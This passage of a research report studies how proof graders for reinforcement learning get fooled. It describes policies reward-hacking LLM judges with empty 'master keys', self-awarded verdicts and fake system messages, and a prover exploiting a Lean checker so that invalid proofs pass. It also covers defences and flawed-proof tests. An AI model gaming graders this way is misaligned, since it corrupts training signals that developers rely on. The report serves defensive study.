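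Extra translation attempts improved accuracy more than extra proof attempts. On a set of applied mathematics problems, with four proof attempts per statement, raising the number of translation attempts from one to four increased DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. With four translation attempts, raising the number of proof attempts from one to four increased it from 23.7% to 30.3%.

Step-by-step proving takes a lot of computation. Safe averaged about eight model calls per step, or about 245,000 calls for a batch of 1,024 proofs with 30 steps each. That is 20 times as many as judging each whole proof twelve times under the any-reject rule. Halving the limit on proof attempts would reduce the total to about 113,000. Liu and colleagues name the computation required as an obstacle to using Safe in reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work. HERMES needs fewer checks, about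 10 per AIME problem, because the model chooses which steps are critical. A grader would have to make that choice itself, since a policy in training could earn more reward by leaving out its weakest steps.

### Proving a different statement

A Lean proof establishes the Lean statement, which may not be what the solution claimed. The experts who audited HERMES judged one in five of the AIME translations unfaithful, even though the system had already compared each translation with the original.

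Lean can easily miss an error that the translator copies into a theorem's hypothesis, as a variation on one of Safe's examples shows. In Safe's example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution says that the original price was $36. The Lean theorem takes "sale price = 0.4 × original price" as a hypothesis and proves that the original price is 36, which is correct. If a solution instead confuses "60% off" with "60% of the price" and answers $24, a translator that follows its reasoning will write "sale price = 0.6 × original price" as the hypothesis. Lean will then prove that the original price is 24, because the arithmetic is sound and Lean doesn't check whether the hypothesis matches the problem.

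A translation can also go wrong in these ways:

- It adds a condition that the proof never established, such as x > 0.
- Its hypotheses contradict each other, in which case Lean can prove any conclusion from them.
- It uses a Lean convention that differs from ordinary mathematics. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, for instance, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

The prover can test for contradictory hypotheses by trying to derive a contradiction from them alone. Finding the other mistakes requires comparing the translation's meaning with the original's, which a language model usually does. Translation can therefore reintroduce the grader's blind spots. For example, a model that overlooks a missing condition in the proof may add it in the translation without noticing.

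Translation has improved since these 2025 systems. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model that produced an acceptable Lean version of 97% to 100% of the problems in each of seven benchmarks, with up to eight attempts and feedback from tools. A language model judged whether the Lean version matched the original problem's meaning, so these figures have the same weakness. Problem statements are also easier to translate than a step in the middle of a proof, whose meaning depends on what comes before it.

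### Claims that no tool can test

The grader needs a rule for claims it cannot check. Treating them as errors would reject most correct proofs. HERMES proved 76% of translated AIME steps. If Lean could confirm correct steps at that rate, and failures were independent, it would confirm all ten steps of a correct ten-step proof only 6% of the time.

The loss would also fall unevenly across subjects. Ospanov and colleagues sorted by subject 100 steps that HERMES had confirmed and 100 that it could neither prove nor disprove. Geometry accounted for 7 of the confirmed steps and 30 of the undecided ones, while equations and polynomials accounted for 37 and 13. They link this to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which has more than 56,000 entries in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry. A policy that loses marks for unconfirmed steps would learn to turn geometry problems into algebra,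 whether or not that makes a better proof.

Accepting uncheckable claims has the opposite problem, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on IneqMath may illustrate. All its solutions passed the calculation judge, although only 5.5% of its answers were correct. The test limited responses to 10,000 tokens, so many of them probably ended with little or no calculation to check.

The remaining option is to let the language model judge whatever the tool can't, as it would have done anyway. This still changes what the policy learns. In an invented example, a language-model grader accepts 10% of flawed proofs, whether the flaw is in a calculation or in a verbal claim such as "by symmetry, the other case is the same". A new tool catches 90% of the calculation errors that the grader misses, but none of the verbal ones:

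| Flawed proofs that pass | Calculation error | Verbal error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10% | 10% |
| With the tool | 1% | 10% |

If every attempt at a problem is flawed, half with verbal errors and half with errors the tool can catch, the average reward falls from 0.10 to 0.055, which is an improvement at the start of training. But a proof with a verbal error used to earn exactly the average and now earns 0.045 above it, so GRPO begins to reinforce verbal errors. If the policy ends up making only verbal errors, which the tool can't catch, flawed proofs pass 10% of the time again.

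None of these studies trained a policy against such a grader, so the speed of the drift is unknown. A developer can reduce the incentive with a marking scheme that requires key calculations in full and a stricter prompt for claims that no tool has checked. Safe's category of steps that need no verification deserves particular care, because a language model decides what belongs there and a policy could learn to present a doubtful claim as a routine remark.

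A proof may be incomplete even if every step passes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' ordinary-language proofs. Experts reviewed 137 of the proofs and found that 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete. A grader that checked only the steps would pass all 24.

### How LongCat-Flash-Prover exploited a Lean-based reward

Formal proofs don't require translating individual steps, but a policy can still exploit the software around the proof assistant. Meituan's model learned to write complete proofs in Lean, and a program rewarded it if the code compiled and the target theorem was unchanged. The program didn't restrict what else the model could write around the theorem, and the model learned to exploit this to make invalid proofs pass.

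Around step 80 of training, the pass rate on the training problems rose sharply. The developers found the cause, added a stricter check that examines the structure of the whole file, and resumed training from step 80. The table uses 1,024 training problems to compare the exploiting model with the one trained under the repaired checker.

| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
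|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and unchanged theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| All checks, including the new one | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The exploiting model did far better than the repaired one under the old standard but far worse under the new one, which found fewer than three in ten of its rewarded proofs valid. In the repaired run, about 29% of the proofs that met the old standard still failed the new check.

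Such proofs can appear without further training of the policy. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) audited compiled proofs of Putnam competition problems written by a fixed model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Some had passed both compilation and the usual scan for missing parts, yet still relied on a placeholder instead of a proof. At 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from a tree search. At 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively. Bodla and Yang don't claim that the search caused the difference.

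*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes a set-up that closes some of these gaps by putting the checker in a separate host program that the model can't alter. The program confirms that the theorem is unchanged, checks the proof in its original context and does not run if that context already contains the theorem. It also stores the results where the model can't edit them. A grader that runs code on ordinary-language proofs needs the same separation, because the code may come from text that the policy wrote.

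### Full formalization or a hybrid grader

The strongest argument for full formalization is that it needs few translations. If the policy writes the whole proof in Lean, only the problem statement needs translating, once per problem. For a training set of 5,000 problems, people could plausibly review every statement. A hybrid grader that checks 30 steps in each of 1,024 proofs needs about 30,000 new translations per batch, too many for people to review. Lean also checks that the steps form a complete proof.

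The statements still need review. Meituan's developers found that some official Lean statements in public benchmarks didn't match the original problems, and replaced them.

The main drawback used to be that models could prove too little in Lean, but this is changing quickly. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* solves 41.5% with up to 118 attempts per problem. The LongCat report also cites a score of 87.9% for Seed-Prover 1.5, a closed system with an undisclosed search budget. A policy that already solves hard problems in ordinary language may still earn few rewards at first if it has to write Lean.

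Full formalization also trains a different skill. A Lean proof can be valid but almost unreadable, so a developer who wants clear mathematical writing needs a separate reward for it. In Meituan's case, training for Lean also slightly reduced performance elsewhere. The model scored 77.3% on IMO-AnswerBench, compared with 78.6% for the company's earlier general model.

In *Visored* (2026), the model writes its proof in a restricted form of mathematical English that a program can check directly, so no second model has to interpret it. The instructions tell the model to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then convert the solution step by step. They also distinguish between failing to find a proof and finding one with a step the program can't verify. A training reward would need the same distinction to avoid penalizing the policy for the checker's limits.

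Evidence from people's submissions doesn't settle the choice between symbolic calculation and formal verification. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports on a contest that accepted written proofs with or without supporting code. Among submissions with code, those with symbolic calculations had the highest share of correct written proofs (52%), ahead of those with formal verification. But written proofs were more often correct when the accompanying Lean formalization was more complete. Entrants chose their own tools, so neither result shows what the tools contributed.

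If the goal is human-readable proofs, a hybrid grader should give refutations more weight than confirmations. A counterexample is a good reason to withhold marks once a second check has confirmed that it applies to the original claim. The grader shouldn't award marks just because a step was confirmed, since that would reward padding, and the confirmed statement may differ from the one in the proof.

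## Rejecting empty answers, embedded instructions and self-awarded verdicts

A calculation tool has nothing to check in a submission that contains no mathematics. If the language model that grades it accepts it anyway, the policy earns full reward without attempting a proof. Three kinds of text can have this effect:

- A *master key* is a response with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, that a grader accepts as correct.
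- An *embedded instruction* is text addressed to the grader, such as a command to give full marks or an imitation of a system message.
- A *self-verdict* is a statement inside the submission that the proof is correct, verified or worth full marks.

A simple program can often catch a master key because the key is submitted in place of a proof. Embedded instructions and self-verdicts can also appear inside a serious attempt. Self-verdicts are especially hard to filter because legitimate proofs contain similar text, such as a last line that states the claim is proved.

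Graders that write out their judgements are vulnerable to these exploits for two reasons. First, a grader may solve the problem itself instead of reading the submission. If the reference answer is 12 and the response is only a colon, the grader can work out 12 itself, see that it matches the reference and write "correct". Second, the grader reads its instructions, the problem and the submission as one stream of text. Only the prompt's wording and layout separate the developer's rules from the policy's text, so the grader can mistake a command in the submission for part of its task.

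### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B to supply the reward. The run failed, with the policy's responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were promises to solve the problem step by step. The grader accepted about 90% of these responses.

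Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders with ten master keys, including a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. They submitted each key as the whole response to questions from five datasets, so every acceptance was a false one. The table gives the percentage accepted on average over all keys and datasets, for the competition problems in MATH, and for the worst combination of key and dataset.

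| Grader (2025 or earlier) | Average | MATH | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 78.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 17.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 22.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 25.6 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7 | 13.8 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 37.3 |

Acceptance rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the question set and the phrase. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on one set of general questions and 28% on AIME problems. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time on the same AIME problems, so a developer who tested only "Solution" would have thought this grader safe.

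### Model size, reasoning and the question

Larger graders were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest master keys, but it could barely grade. False acceptances rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference answer. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

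One of the two changes tested had the grader reason before giving its verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. The other removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Each table cell gives the average percentage of master keys accepted.

| Grader and dataset | Direct verdict | Reasoning and vote | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school problems | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
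| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, grade-school problems | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, open-ended general questions | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 |

Reasoning and voting made Qwen2.5-7B much worse, though they helped some Llama models. The test changed both at once, so it can't show which one made Qwen worse.

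Removing the question helps, which supports the explanation that graders solve the problem themselves, since a grader can't solve a problem it doesn't see. But this defence isn't reliable either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a different prompt that also left out the question, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the paper's problems.

It is also hard to apply to proofs. A grader that isn't shown the statement the policy had to prove may accept a valid proof of an easier one. A detailed marking scheme or reference solution could partly replace the problem, but a grader without either needs to see the problem itself.

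### Proof graders and 2026 models

The graders in these tests compared responses with a known final answer, so their error rates don't carry over to graders that assess a whole argument. Some features of proof grading should make master keys less effective. For example, a grader that has to list which checkpoints of a marking scheme the submission reached will have trouble finding any in a response that contains only a colon. Other features could make the problem worse. The statement in a proof problem is normally true, so a strong grader that attempts the proof itself will often succeed and may then credit the submission with its own argument. If the grader is given a reference solution, it could also confuse that with the submission.

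A developer can test this by submitting a set of empty responses to the actual grader for each training problem. No expert has to mark them, because every one should get 0.

Recent models still need this test. Lyu and colleagues audited two open models from 2026 on 471 problems with final answers, using 14 strings that contain no mathematical work. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of the problems.

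### How often graders believe claims and commands

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of self-awarded verdict on the same 471 problems. (Yuzhen Huang led this study, not the Yanxing Huang who led the one on pessimistic verification.) The submissions claimed to be correct without showing any working, appealed to some authority for their correctness, or included a verdict written as if by the grader. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the grader accepted.

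| Grader (2025 or earlier) | Empty symbols | Claim of correctness | Claim of authority | Planted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 61.6 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 37.8 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 28.5 | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1 | 16.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Models specialized in mathematics were easier to fool than general models of the same size. Qwen2.5-72B looks safe in Huang and colleagues' test, although it did very badly in Zhao and colleagues' test. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. In their prompt for general models, Huang and colleagues omitted the question and told the grader to reject nonsensical answers.

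The table averages over many strings in each category, which can also make a grader look safer than it is, because a policy in training can settle on the string the grader accepts most often. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the empty symbols overall, but in Lyu and colleagues' audit it accepted a single opening brace 69% of the time.

There is less evidence on embedded instructions, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, covers attacks in which someone plants text that makes a judge choose the attacker's response. A policy in training does not plan such an attack, and can learn it only if it sometimes writes text of this kind. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, a fake system message passed on 30% of problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and on 0.6% with Qwen3.6-35B.

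A submission can also contain real work alongside a self-awarded verdict. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that, in training on programming tasks, judges were less accurate on cheating programs that came with explanations or a printed message that all tests had passed. The message had a tiny effect (correlation −0.035).

### Which weakness a policy finds first

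A weakness matters in training only if the policy produces the text in question and the grader rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share containing the pattern × share of those accepted.

They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on problems with final answers. The untrained policy wrote one of their 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. Each setting in the table has two competing patterns. The grader is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and each training step has 256 responses.

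| Setting and pattern | Share of responses | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A: claim of correctness | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B: claim of correctness | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B: imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 |

The policy exploited the claim of authority first in setting A and the claim of correctness first in setting B. Exposure predicted both results, but acceptance rate alone would have given the wrong prediction for A, and frequency alone the wrong one for B. In all 12 of the study's main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six.

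All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where acceptances are rare and each one had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. Proof training tends to use hard problems, so it has the same weakness.

When the researchers planted no patterns, 300 steps of training produced no exploitation. But Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed without planting, presumably because opening phrases are common in ordinary solutions. Self-verdicts may be fairly common in proofs too, while commands to the grader should be rare unless the policy's training data contains them. A developer can check by counting opening phrases, self-verdicts and commands in a few thousand of the starting policy's proofs.

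### Cleaning the submission

The simplest defences filter the response before it reaches the grader. A program can extract only the proof, which the policy has to write in an agreed place, and discard everything else. If it finds no proof there, the reward should be zero. When a response had no boxed answer, Lyu and colleagues' program instead passed on the last 1,000 characters, so the planted strings reached the grader unchanged. Strict extraction wrongly rejects some correct answers. In a hand audit of 200 responses, five had a correct answer that wasn't in a box. Extraction also doesn't remove text that the policy writes inside the proof.

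The program can then reject submissions below a minimum amount of content. This would have blocked most of the false acceptances in the training runs of *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), where 88% of the responses that an unprotected grader wrongly accepted were empty. But a minimum length isn't enough, because a policy in one of Huang and colleagues' runs learned to write long strings of gibberish as well as single symbols. Lyu and colleagues' detectors treat a response as a real attempt if it has a boxed answer, at least three digits or at least two mathematical expressions. The detectors flagged all 6,123 answers in a collection of such tricks and none of 12,500 reference solutions.

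A policy can easily satisfy a rule like this by adding a few formulas. It can also switch to another pattern when a rule blocks one, as it did in all four runs where Lyu and colleagues tested this. Blocking the pattern that originally came first, as they did in two of those runs, delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. The minimum should be a pass-or-fail condition, since a reward that grows with the amount of content would encourage padding.

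Next, the program can strip markup that doesn't belong in a proof, such as hidden comments, markers that imitate the start of a new conversation turn, and tags in the format the grader uses for its score. It can also convert look-alike characters to ordinary letters. One policy has already learned to use odd markup against a small judge. Stripping needs care because mathematics uses the same symbols. A program that deletes everything between "<" and ">" turns "0 < a and b > 1" into "0 1". Deleting a tag can also join the text on either side into a new tag, so rejecting a submission that contains forbidden markup is safer than repairing it.

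Li and colleagues collected short strings that graders wrongly accepted, then filtered out those containing special symbols, conversation markers, answer labels or verdict words. This reduced the false-acceptance rate from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, a model trained to check mathematical answers, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, because that grader also accepted ordinary words.

In those tests the string was the entire response. Li and colleagues also added the strings to the end of wrong solutions, which is closer to what a policy might do in proof training. Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of these responses, and the Qwen and Gemma graders accepted at most 23%. A minimum-content rule wouldn't catch such responses, because they already contain a serious attempt.

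A developer could grade a sample of flawed proofs twice, with and without an added claim that the proof is correct. If the claim raises the average mark, the grader is giving credit for it. Filtering out every such claim instead would damage honest proofs.

### Separating the submission from the grader's instructions

Developers can mark the submission as untrusted data in the grader's prompt by putting the proof between delimiters and instructing the grader to treat everything inside them as material to grade, ignoring any commands or verdicts. The program should generate a new random delimiter for each call, so that the policy can't learn to write the closing one and then add text that looks like the developer's instructions.

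Marking the submission as data still relies on the grader following an instruction, which graders don't always do. Zhao and colleagues told the grader to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the empty ones. Huang and colleagues told the grader to reject nonsense, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30% of the empty symbols. Marking the submission might work better against commands than against master keys, which contain no command to ignore.

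The program that reads the grader's output also needs protection. Graders often quote the proof in their analysis, so a program that searches the whole analysis for a phrase such as "full marks" may find a self-verdict that the grader quoted in order to criticize it. The grader should give its mark in a fixed field after the analysis, and the program should accept only an allowed value in that field.

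The program also needs a rule for unreadable grader output. Lyu and colleagues count it as a rejection. If the program dropped the proof from the group instead, the policy would benefit from making a bad proof confusing enough to break the grader's output. In the earlier example of four proofs with one accepted, a rejected proof had an advantage of −0.58, whereas a dropped proof would have an advantage of 0. A reasonable compromise is to ask the grader once more and give a 0 if the output is still unreadable. Safe parsing only keeps the program from misreading the verdict, which may still be wrong.

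### Retraining the grader on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues trained the grader itself to reject empty answers. They started with 160,000 examples of questions, reference answers, responses and verdicts. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. These sentences typically described the approach without solving any of the problem. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples.

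The repaired 7B grader accepted 0.1% of the master keys on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten keys appeared in its training data. It also didn't become too strict. Its agreement with human judges (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the original Qwen2.5-7B.

The truncated answers explain only part of the improvement. A grader fine-tuned from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1% on average, down from 12.6% before fine-tuning, though the fine-tuned graders also used a different prompt. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers had its largest effect on the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

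Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always make a grader harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that became more accurate on normal responses but accepted claims of authority 35% of the time, up from 22%. A policy trained against it began to exploit it after about 450 steps, which didn't happen with the original grader in their runs.

The variety of the negative examples matters more than their number. When Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on a collection dominated by a few kinds of string, its false-acceptance rate on unfamiliar strings barely changed, from 30% to 32%. Giving nine kinds equal weight in training reduced the rate to 10%. Training on only five strings made the grader too strict, so it accepted only 83.5% of correct answers.

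Li and colleagues also tested a retrained grader in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH problems ten times with the original Qwen3-30B as the grader and ten times with a retrained version.

| Ten training runs each | Original grader | Retrained grader |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 200 false acceptances | 5 | 0 |
| Average false acceptances per run | 655 | 42 |
| Precision | 52.5% | 87.9% |

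This is the most direct evidence here that retraining the grader protects a policy, but the policy was tiny and the task was to find final answers. Even with the retrained grader, about one in eight accepted responses was wrong.

A grader trained to output a verdict without writing any reasoning can also resist these tricks. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against such a model, xVerify-3B, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o throughout. They argue that a submission has less to manipulate when the grader writes no reasoning. But Qwen2.5-72B also gave direct verdicts when it accepted most of Zhao and colleagues' master keys, so xVerify's training probably matters too. A proof grader usually has to reason about the argument, but a model like xVerify could reject empty submissions before the proof grader runs.

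A fluent proof with a false lemma passes all these defences. It is in the right place, has substantial mathematical content, and contains no forbidden markup or commands. The grader's output is easy to read, and retraining on truncated answers has taught the grader only that a proof needs content. Such training could even do harm if the grader learns to treat detailed work as a sign of correctness. Negative examples for a proof grader therefore need to include complete, serious proofs with a single decisive flaw.

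## Testing the grader with deliberately flawed proofs before training

A complete proof with one decisive flaw is as useful for testing a grader as for retraining it. Natural mistakes are awkward test material, because an expert has to find them first and may miss the same ones as the grader. In an *injected-error test*, the tester starts from a correct proof and puts the flaw in, and so knows where it is and how serious it is. The procedure has six steps:

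1. Collect correct proofs, including some in the policy's own style.
2. Put one flaw into a copy of each proof, and note its type and the mark that the copy deserves.
3. Have experts mark the copies without telling them where the flaw is. Drop any copy in which they don't agree that there is one.
4. Reword each original without changing the mathematics, and reword the flawed copy in the same way.
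5. Run the grader on every version separately, with the prompt, marking scheme and aggregation rule that it will use in training.
6. Count the acceptances for each type of flaw.

The earlier problem about the sequence a₁ = 1, aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c can serve as an example. The correct proof shows that if a term is at most 2c + 2, so is the next one. A flawed copy could replace this step with the claim that the sequence is bounded because every term above 2c + 2 is followed by a smaller one. Every such term is followed by a smaller one, but that doesn't make the sequence bounded. The sequence 1, 10, 1, 100, 1, 1000, … also falls after every large term, and it is unbounded. The flawed copy omits the argument for terms below 2c + 2. Under the marking scheme, it should receive 3 out of 7, with 1 mark for the inequality and 2 for combining it with the rule for the sequence.

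Experts are necessary because an edit can be harmless. For example, changing the inequality d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1 to d(m) ≤ m/2 + 2 leaves it true, and the rest of the proof still works with a slightly larger bound.

The original and the rewording show why a grader rejects the flawed copy. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Grader | Original | Reworded original | Flawed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
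| Finds the flaws | 95% | 94% | 10% |
| Rejects almost everything | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| Matches the text against a published solution | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| Accepts anything fluent | 95% | 95% | 93% |

A test with only the flawed copies would make the second grader look best and the third look as good as the first. The reworded flawed copy reveals another weakness, where a grader catches a flaw in plain prose but misses the same flaw in confident prose.

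### Judges that missed a changed number

CoT-Pass@k is a benchmark measure that counts a right answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) ran a paired test on solutions with final answers. They used a program to make four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models. Every wrong number was close to the right one. The table gives the percentage of solutions accepted by a majority of three judgements.

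| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B (2026) | R1-distill 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle had no measurable effect on any of the judges. In the last two rows, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions that use the wrong answer throughout more often than solutions that are wrong only at the end, even though the former have more wrong lines. Their verdicts seem to depend mainly on whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. That would be a serious weakness in a proof grader, because the problem already states what a proof has to conclude, so even a flawed proof nearly always reaches the right conclusion.

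Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected the steps after it. Long solutions contain side calculations, so some acceptances in the second row may be reasonable. This doesn't explain the acceptances in the last row, where the solution's answer is certainly wrong.

Simple edits like these also leave out the persuasive writing that surrounds a flaw in a real proof. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for graders of formal proofs, uses Claude Opus 4.5 to write the flawed versions. Some include comments justifying the faulty step as if it were correct, and others are long, sophisticated-looking proofs with many intermediate lemmas. Both kinds would be easy to reproduce in natural-language proofs, which come with their own explanations.

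### TROJAN's flaws and their marks

For each of the 48 hand-made solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Ospanov and colleagues picked a target mark at random, then damaged enough of the reference solution to bring its mark down to the target under the marking scheme. Damaging a fundamental step lost more marks because later steps depend on it.

Two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of these solutions and differed by at most one point on 85%. A grader that is one point off on a particular proof may therefore be no worse than a second expert.

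None of the 14 models in the main comparison agreed with the experts as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. The usual adjustments didn't help much either. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Ospanov and colleagues tried three prompts, majority votes, and four reward models that picked the best of 16 judgements. Agreement stayed between 0.52 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

Writing flaws by hand is slow, so they also built a generator, TROJAN. Claude Opus 4.6 is given a problem, its reference solution, its marking scheme, the marks that the flawed proof should earn on each item, and one human example. It then writes the proof. It may closely paraphrase the parts that should earn full marks, and it puts errors into the others. Under a second prompt, the same model acts as a critic: it looks for the errors, compares them with the intended marks and suggests revisions. The loop ends when the critic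 has accepted the proof in two consecutive rounds, or after five rounds.

Agreement with the experts fell from 0.88 to 0.68 when the limit was raised from five rounds to seven, although each setting had only ten test proofs.

In a larger audit, two experts marked 50 generated proofs. The intended mark was within one point of the experts' in 83% of cases. The experts were never more than one point apart, so the other 17% are mostly wrong labels rather than differences in judgment. In a pass-or-fail test, if a proof labelled 4 deserves a 6, a grader that correctly accepts it is counted as making a false acceptance.

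Fine-tuning on the generated proofs improved both the 9B model discussed earlier and Qwen3.5-27B. With the reference and marking scheme in the prompt, the 27B model's agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.47, and its average over-marking fell from 1.54 points to 0.77. Both models were tested on TROJAN's own synthetic proofs, so part of the gain may come from learning how Claude plants errors.

### Whether injected flaws resemble a policy's own

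On solutions to problems from the same olympiad, the models' agreement with the assigned marks was 0.07 lower on average for proofs with hand-made flaws than for proofs with generated ones. Results on the two sets were closely correlated (0.89), so the generated proofs seem good enough for comparing graders, though they slightly overstate how well the graders perform.

Neither set contains proofs by a policy trained against a grader, and the flaws in such proofs are probably different. A proof with an injected flaw otherwise follows a sound plan, but a policy that can't solve a problem may take the wrong approach entirely, and the gap in its proof tends to fall where the problem is hard. Training also favours flaws that the grader misses, which a tester can't know in advance.

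One compromise is to let a model make its own mistakes in a limited part of a proof. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, hid key steps of reference proofs and had models fill them in. The models often made errors without being told to. Of DeepSeek-R1's completions for problems from the US olympiad, 635 were labelled flawed and only 80 correct. Yang and colleagues describe the typical error as a small omission or an unjustified transition that is harder to notice than the errors in proofs written from scratch. The drawback is that someone then has to decide which completions are wrong.

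A tester needs two sets of proofs. The first contains proofs with deliberately inserted flaws. Because the tester knows the right verdict for these, they can be used to measure how well the grader detects each type of flaw. The second is a sample of the starting policy's own proofs, which experts mark to find out which types of flaw the policy produces and how often.

### Shortcuts in the test set

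A grader can score well on a collection of natural proofs without checking their reasoning, a weakness that pairs don't have. In the NVIDIA study, the rule based on the word "triangle" and a row of dashes scored 65% on 292 human-marked proofs. The word "triangle" was useful because language models get so many geometry proofs wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a small classifier on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text. It scored 75%, more than five points better than Claude Sonnet 4.

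The triangle rule would score 50% on injected pairs. Both copies are about the same problem and have the same layout, so the rule would give them the same verdict and be right about only one.

Errors in the human labels also limit how well such a set can distinguish between graders. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.7% on one such set, where the human markers' estimated accuracy was 90.4%, so even a much better grader would have had little room to score higher.

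Mahdavi and colleagues added the balanced test described earlier to guard against shortcuts. They chose 19 hard final-answer problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once but less than 70% of the time. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from that model and Qwen3-235B. A judge that goes by the type of problem or by which model wrote the solution gets a precision of only 50%.

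The table repeats the earlier figures for the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B judge and adds the result for the judge trained on human verdicts. The third column follows from the published precision and acceptance rates. The GIMO prompt is stricter than the OPC prompt.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC prompt, before training | 67% | 44% | 60% |
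| OPC prompt, after training | 17% | 10% | 63% |
| GIMO prompt, before training | 16% | 8% | 65% |

Training had almost the same effect as switching to the stricter prompt. The judge accepted far fewer solutions of both kinds but hardly got better at telling them apart.

On the 204 competition proofs, the same training had more than doubled the judge's precision. The contrast may arise because Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs in that set, so a judge could identify many of them by the quality of the writing. In the balanced test, the same two models wrote both the correct and incorrect solutions in the same style.

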